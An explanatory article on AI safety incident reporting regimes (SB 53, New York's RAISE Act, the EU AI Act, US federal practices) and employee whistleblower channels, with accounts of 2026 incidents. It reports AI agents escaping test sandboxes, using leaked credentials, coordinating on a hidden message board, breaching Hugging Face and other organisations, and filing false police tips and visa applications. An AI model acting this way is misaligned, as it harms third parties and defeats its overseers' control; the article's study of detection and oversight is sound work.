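# AI safety incident reporting and employee disclosure channels

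## What incident reports and employee disclosures are

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. Most of the information a government would want about an incident is in the logs of the company that built or ran the system, or is known to its staff. That information can come out through a company report, in which the developer notifies a government body of the incident. It can also come out through an employee disclosure, in which a worker reports a danger or violation to someone inside or outside the company.

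Both routes are new to AI, and public databases came first. The AI Incident Database, opened to the public in 2020, collects press reports and other public documents about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking the companies to let staff take their concerns to outsiders. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treated whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting as two separate policy instruments. California's legislature put both into one statute, SB 53, that same year. The law requires developers of the largest models to report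 certain incidents and to protect employees who raise safety concerns. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already included a duty to report serious incidents. Neither law defines the general term "incident", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

### From an event to a lesson

The following case is invented. On 3 March a developer is testing an AI agent, a model with software tools that let it carry out a long task on its own. Its task is to fix a fault in a copy of a billing program, on a test network that the operators believe is closed. The agent finds a password that an administrator left in a configuration file, logs in to a supplier's live server, copies a file it needs and finishes the repair. This causes no damage, and the supplier does not notice it.

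So far the information exists only as a few lines in a log. If the developer keeps no record of the agent's network traffic, or nobody reads it, the event goes unreported. Automated monitors catch only some of these events. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Faults in a commercial cloud service are very different from an agent leaving its test network, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much detection depends on staff.

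On 24 March an engineer investigating a slow test sees the supplier's address in the log. The detection lag, the time from the event to the company's discovery of it, is 21 days. She might not tell anyone, because she takes the login for an ordinary bug or knows that a release is due on Friday. If she does, she will probably use an internal channel, the company's own procedure for receiving employees' concerns. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the process at one AI laboratory, where employees report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform and staff then decide how intensively to investigate each case. Alerts of moderate severity from the laboratory's monitoring system go to dedicated safety and security teams. A separate channel takes anonymous reports that the company is breaking its own rules.

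The engineer's manager then decides whether the event counts as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), advises developers to set their criteria and severity scores in advance. A manager without such criteria has to rely on intuition, and a busy one might close the ticket because the agent completed its task and nobody complained.

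If the manager passes the matter on, lawyers compare it with the reporting threshold, the severity or type of event at which a duty to report begins. Current statutes set that threshold mostly by serious harm, and the event of 3 March falls well below it. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said even this far larger incident did not meet the state's threshold. A company without a duty to report can still do so voluntarily, but its lawyers have a reason to advise against it. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and these facts are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the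 next incident (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

Suppose the company reports anyway, and its letter reaches the regulator on 7 April. The notification lag, the time from discovery to telling a government or the party affected, is then 14 days. The two lags have different remedies, so it matters which is longer. Hoefer recounts a real case in which a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would have barely shortened that delay, because nearly all of it came before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

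Information can also stop at the regulator, which may file the letter and do nothing more. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond national handling to international coordination. OpenAI notified authorities in the EU of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules require neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

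In the last step, which makes the others worthwhile, a second developer reads what happened and searches its own logs for the same thing. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, model developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. But the second developer needs enough detail to know what to search for, and public accounts often leave it out. The cybersecurity company Manifold Security examined 59 public cases, from July 2025 to September 2026, of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause, 12% gave the exact model and version, and the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.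 Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, and its count cannot include cases that never became public.

### The employee's route

The engineer in the invented case has known about the login since 24 March. If her manager closes the ticket or the lawyers advise silence, she can still get the information past them through an employee disclosure. Disclosure doesn't help with the first gap, however, because if nobody noticed an event, no employee can disclose it.

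An employee can also use an external channel, which is a regulator, a prosecutor or another outside body that receives employees' concerns. Internal and external channels can be used in sequence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside evaluators who work inside a developer, suggests that a significant concern should go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if it is especially serious or remains unresolved, and in exceptional cases to a government body. This order gives the developer a chance to fix the problem before outsiders hear of it. The paper concedes that the later steps may be hard to establish as long as such assessments are voluntary.

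A reporting channel can be confidential, meaning the recipient knows who the reporter is but withholds her name, or anonymous, meaning the recipient doesn't know who she is. Confidentiality lets a regulator contact her again, ask for relevant logs and judge how well placed she was to see what she describes, but she has to trust the regulator to keep her identity secret. Anonymity removes that risk but makes follow-up questions harder, unless the channel can carry messages in both directions. It also gives less protection in a small team, because a report that quotes a log only three people have read narrows the possible reporters to those three.

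By TIME's count, thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter of 4 June 2024, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six are anonymous on the list of signatures, including every signatory who then worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

It argues that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. It says the companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, none to share it with the public, and financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, it argues, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but broad confidentiality agreements forbid employees to speak to anyone except the company. It adds that ordinary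 whistleblower protection is not enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks in question are not yet illegal to run.

The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, nor retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which staff can reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
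3. It will support open criticism, with room to protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth promise was the most demanding, and the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public. The letter asked companies for promises. Statutory protection for employees is separate and has its own conditions.

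### What counts as an incident

Whether the login of 3 March is an incident depends on which definition the manager has to hand. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets common terms and standards for its member countries, requires harm that has actually happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, list the harms that qualify:

- injury or harm to people's health;
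- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these is an AI hazard. The OECD counts near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, as hazards. If the file the agent copied was the supplier's intellectual property, the login may be an incident. If the agent had logged in and touched nothing, the login would be a hazard at most.

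The OECD drew the line there for several reasons. Its review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments found that they commonly use "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Its definition also draws on the category of serious incident in what was then the draft EU AI Act. Separate terms also let each country choose whether to require reports of incidents alone or of hazards as well. The drawback is that "hazard" is broad enough to include both a near miss on a test network and an open letter about human extinction. The OECD's monitor, which gathers cases from news media, has an entry for the employees' warnings of June 2024, *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024), on the ground that the coverage described a credible potential future harm.

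The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The database includes near harm because its founders wanted to make repeat incidents less likely, and an event that nearly did harm can have the same causes as one that did. They took civil aviation as their model. According to the database, decades of iterative safety improvement there have led to an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The database can also use a broad definition more easily than a legislature can, because an entry places no duty on anyone.

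It counts an event as near harm only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have done harm, and something independent of the system broke the chain. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power meets this test. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the built-in safeguard worked. The editors record a risk that has not yet produced any event separately, as an "issue". Outsiders often cannot tell these cases apart. In one set of 100 incidents that the AI Incident Database shows by outcome, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

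Both definitions are based on harm, which can overlook what matters when an agent escapes its limits. The October 2026 federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is based on control instead. (It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order tells US agencies to use that term for AI.) It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed, whether or not anyone outside is affected. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker induced, for instance by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. By this definition, the 3 March login is plainly an incident. If the attempt had failed because the password had expired the day before, it would have been a control near miss.

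In the database, a "near miss" is therefore an event that came close to causing harm, while in the federal guidance it is one that came close to a loss of control. Older industries have tended to count near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of US nuclear rules, which cover any event that could have disabled the backup system for removing leftover heat from a reactor, even if the system never failed and wasn't needed at the time.

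### Warning, learning and accountability

How wide the definition should be depends on what the reports are for. One purpose is to warn people who can still act, such as a supplier who should change a password. Another is to learn what caused an incident so that other developers can remove the same causes. The third is accountability, which requires establishing who knew what and whether they did what they should have.

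Company reports are the most useful for learning from incidents, because the developer has the logs, can rerun the test and can trace the root cause. An engineer who discloses on her own usually has only part of the evidence and may have no right to copy the rest. A common format also helps, because it lets readers compare cases across companies and countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for such a format, seven of them mandatory.

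Whether an incident report or an employee disclosure gives the better warning depends on whether an incident has happened yet. If an AI agent has entered a supplier's server, the developer can call the supplier the same day and say exactly which machine to check. Before any incident, the company has nothing to report, and an employee who believes that safety tests are being cut short may be the only possible source of a warning. Many of the risks in the "Right to Warn" letter had not yet led to an incident.

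Accountability depends more on employees, since a company that reports on itself chooses which facts to include. An engineer who saw the log on 24 March can contradict a report that dates the discovery to April. Outsiders can later hold a developer to its report, but this makes developers guarded when they write reports, and other developers learn less from guarded reports. To ease this conflict, GovAI's brief recommends pilots of safe harbour arrangements, which limit the penalties or the legal use that can follow from a prompt and candid report. It also recommends requiring an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that the company's account is not the only one.

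## What AI developers must report to governments

California and the European Union require some AI developers to report incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no such statute. In October 2026 a White House task force still declared reporting mandatory, and a week later three federal agencies published voluntary practices. These regimes differ in who must report, which events they must report, to whom and how quickly, what a company risks by not reporting, and how much the public eventually learns.

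### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Its reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by further training an existing model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

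The duty begins when the company discovers a critical safety incident. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), alters them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
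3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and somebody dies or is injured as a result.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;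 or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

Most of the categories on this list apply only after someone has been hurt or something very expensive has happened. Deception of the developer is the exception, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable only if it falls under this clause. But the developer has to judge for itself whether the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, and two companies could reasonably judge the same log differently. The other categories leave a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell California.

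Earlier versions of the bill were broader. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes legislators had made to answer opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, once in the Business and Professions Code, for companies' duty to report, and once in the Labor Code, for the protection of employees who raise concerns. Commentaries sometimes give the Labor Code definition, which is wider because it includes unauthorised access to model weights that results only in property damage. A theft of weights that cost a company money but injured no one would therefore be a critical safety incident under the employee provisions, but the company would not have to report it.

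A company must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates California's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. If the company discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must report the risk within 24 hours of discovering it to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. The law sets no deadline for noticing an incident, but large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined if they don't follow these published procedures.

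The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. SB 53 does not require companies to give a root cause or to amend a report when they learn more, though they may amend it. Members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism, but the Office is only required to review reports from developers.

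Large developers also give the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries cover what could go wrong, so they may give the state some warning that the incident reports cannot.

The public sees very little of the incident reports, which are exempt from California's Public Records Act. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models of this size, so it will be hard to say much about an incident without identifying the company. The Office and the state's Attorney General may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

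A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. For any company large enough to be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Frontier developers with annual revenue below $500 million have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

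### New York and Illinois

According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act tied safety incidents to a threshold of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version instead adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

The main change for companies is a shorter reporting deadline. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, put it at 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. They describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar, except that New York requires more detail in developers' published safety frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,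 as well as a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports.

A shorter deadline helps only with events that the definition covers. Developers must tell New York sooner than California about a loss of control that kills someone, but they don't have to tell either state about one that nearly kills someone.

Illinois's SB 315 also contains reporting provisions for AI companies. One incident at a company with users across the country may fall under several state laws at once. California's SB 53 has a procedure for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own requirements, but no such procedure for another state's law, so a developer that has reported to New York within three days must still report to California.

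### The EU's duties for models and for systems

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind the major chatbots, separately from "high-risk" systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants. The Act imposes a separate duty to report serious incidents for each category, and the two duties differ in who receives the reports and when they take effect.

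Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets the reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to Kodama and Chen, this covers every company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, grants a waiver. The threshold is a tenth of California's.

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI turns this into deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and a company that declines still has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Signatories report to the AI Office, and the time they have depends on the harm:

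- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The five-day category is the most important difference from California's rules, because a breach can qualify without any injury. It also covers intrusions like those in 2026, when AI agents entered other organisations' computers, though a provider could argue that a small intrusion is not "serious".

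The Code also asks for much more information. Signatories must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Reports must give the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns found through monitoring, and the corrective measures the company has taken or recommends. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years. They must also tell the businesses and users that build on their models how to report incidents. This matters because a developer may never see what happens inside a customer's product.

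The AI Office has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2026. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules do not provide for routine publication of the reports.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a finished high-risk system to report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues define a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not cover near misses.

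The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, in the country where the incident happened. The provider has two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other incidents. Member states set the penalties. One event can trigger both duties. For example, if software that ranks emergency calls is built on a large general-purpose model and contributes to a death, the software's provider and the model's provider may each have ten days to report, but to different authorities.

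Article 73 has little practical effect so far. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until those dates, the European reporting duty that applies in practice is the one on developers of the largest models.

### The White House statement

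On 4 October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later the Force made its first public statement on incidents, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. The Force said that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the harm. It considers this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays a position first reported by Axios.

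The Super Intelligence Force expected companies to report immediately and to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to RMF24's Polish report, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the warning also covered late reports and inadequate repairs. But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

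No federal law or regulation requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian analysis from November. Bills that would have required such reports have stalled in Congress, and the Force is not a regulator. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in late September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify regulators.

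Clayton's own remarks also suggest that the statement did not create a binding duty. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October, eight days after the statement, he cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements. The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027.

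Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI Task Force, told CNBC on 12 October that developers must notify the government when problems arise, and he pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as ways to hold them accountable (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Those laws penalise harm and negligence, and a company that had concealed an incident would be in a worse position if a case came to court, so it would be unwise to ignore Kupor's statement. However, the laws don't set a deadline for reporting, provide a form or define "incident".

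The Force has since begun work on the missing parts. Hoefer writes that the Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, at its first formal meeting to work out how laboratories should report breaches, hacks and similar events to the federal government. The protocols were still under discussion four weeks later.

By then the emphasis had moved from threats to incentives. At a White House meeting on 12 November, the Force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. Officials argued that agencies' criteria for taking regulatory action after a cyber incident may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing important information. This account comes from *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a report in Egypt's Shorouk News that relays Bloomberg,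 whose source was one unnamed official. If agencies follow the advice, companies will have temporary, partial protection from liability before they have a duty to report.

Later federal steps have also created no duty to report incidents. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. The guidance is not a new criminal statute (STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026)). The same week, AI companies met government officials to discuss how to carry out the September accord. The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). The auditors may well find incidents that a company has missed or played down,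 but the accord does not require the company to report them to the government.

### The federal practices

On 16 October, a week after the Force's statement, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. Their category of control incident is much wider than any in the statutes because it requires only that an agent breach its operator's limits without being instructed to, not that it cause harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists some of the agencies' examples from outside cybersecurity: an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders, exploits a weakness introduced by human error, or carries out an unauthorised financial transaction.

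A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". None of the Californian, New York or European reporting duties covers such events as a class.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. An outsider who steals a model's weights causes only a cybersecurity incident, but an agent that copied its own weights to an outside server without instruction would cause a control incident as well.

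According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to meet any existing legal duties, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. They also ask companies to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public where appropriate, as early as feasible. The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report, according to Hoefer. A company that followed them would produce a far better record than California's form requires.

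MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its standard guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST will also study what information AI incident reports need to contain.

California's SB 53 could make voluntary federal guidance of this kind binding. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, after which failing to meet the federal standard violates SB 53. A document that only invites companies to share information would be unlikely to qualify, but a future federal protocol with deadlines might.

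### The duties compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident: mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also some deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
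| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier AI developers | Same definition as California | State of New York | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Annual report by the oversight office |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, normally from 10^25 operations | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | European AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No routine publication |
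| EU, Article 73 (high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident: actual harm | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Set by member states | No routine publication |
| US, White House statement (October 2026) | All AI companies | "Incidents", undefined | Federal government and affected parties | Immediately | None named | Not specified |
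| US, NIST, NSA and CISA practices (October 2026) | Companies that train or evaluate AI agents, voluntarily | Control incident or control near-miss | NIST and NSA | None | None | Details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

If an outsider steals a frontier model's weights and no one is injured, a signatory of the European Code has five days to report the theft. California's and New York's AI laws don't require a report, and the federal practices treat the theft as an ordinary cybersecurity matter. The developer of the agent that logged in to a supplier's server on 3 March would probably not have to report the login to either state. It might have to report to the AI Office if the breach counted as serious, and it could voluntarily report the login to NIST as a control incident.

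This difference in scope matters more than the deadlines. New York's 72-hour deadline has some value, because a second developer could suffer the same failure in the extra days that a 15-day deadline allows. But the events that would be most useful as warnings, because they have not yet hurt anyone, mostly fall outside the binding duties.

### Other countries

Most countries have even less in place. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed the public record of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The public record could omit confidential arrangements between companies and security agencies.

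China regulates AI extensively and has wide powers over its technology companies, but according to Delo's analysis, supervision is scattered among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack the technical capacity for it. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026 is limited by what each government knows, and Delo argues that leading companies in both countries do not currently provide the information those governments would need.

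In November 2026, Australia's government accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting, but companies there have no new obligation in the meantime.

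## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

Most of the AI safety incidents that became public in 2026 happened during a developer's own tests, when an agent reached a live website or another organisation's computers. The developer often took weeks or months to notice, but then usually told the affected party within days. In the best-known case, the breach of Hugging Face, the victim noticed before the developer did. None of these incidents is publicly known to have come to light through an employee disclosure.

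### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 11 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and kept extending their access until 13 July. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around that restriction and looked for material that would help them pass.

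Hugging Face detected the attack itself and stopped it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer wanting to know whether the attack had affected its own data.

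On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved in the attack. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The detection lag, from the start of the breach to the day OpenAI made the connection, was nine days, and the notification lag was less than a day.

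OpenAI was somewhat lucky to find out when it did. The 19 July alert concerned an attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems. The company describes this attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the breach to OpenAI, because its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

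The FBI also seems to have received notice of the breach before OpenAI understood its own part in it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters. The FBI may not have known then that the attacker was an AI agent.

The nine-day figure leaves out a longer history. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble on at least three occasions before the breach:

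- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an internal software server as a message board, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, which were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
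- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the route they knew about and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again by another route.

The leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some employees had seen the central problem about six weeks before the breach, but their knowledge did not reach the people deciding whether testing could safely continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

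OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. Before the breach, it had used such monitoring mostly on models that wrote code for its staff, and much less on research tests. It claims that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after learning what the agents had done and improving its monitors' ability to recognise that behaviour.

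The alert of 27 June did reach people, but they let the test continue, so more alerts alone would not have been enough. Another of OpenAI's changes addresses that failure more directly. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Previously, the test went on unless someone saw a reason to stop it.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

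OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test, and encouraged other laboratories to review theirs.

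The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved, four of which had affected the same organisation, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had begun the review only the week before publication. The review took about a week to find an intrusion that Anthropic had missed for roughly three to four months.

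Anthropic had the transcripts all along, and the delay arose because nobody had searched them for this kind of event. Only about one run in 23,500 was involved, so an employee who opened 100 random transcripts every working day would expect to take about a year to find one. The Hugging Face breach gave Anthropic's reviewers a reason to search and an idea of what to search for.

The models' remarks in the transcripts were also clues. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped after concluding that its target was real. A reviewer or another model can search for such remarks far more quickly than anyone can reconstruct an intrusion from network traffic.

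Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at concerning rates. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. If newer models do misbehave less often, the remaining cases will be even harder to find by chance.

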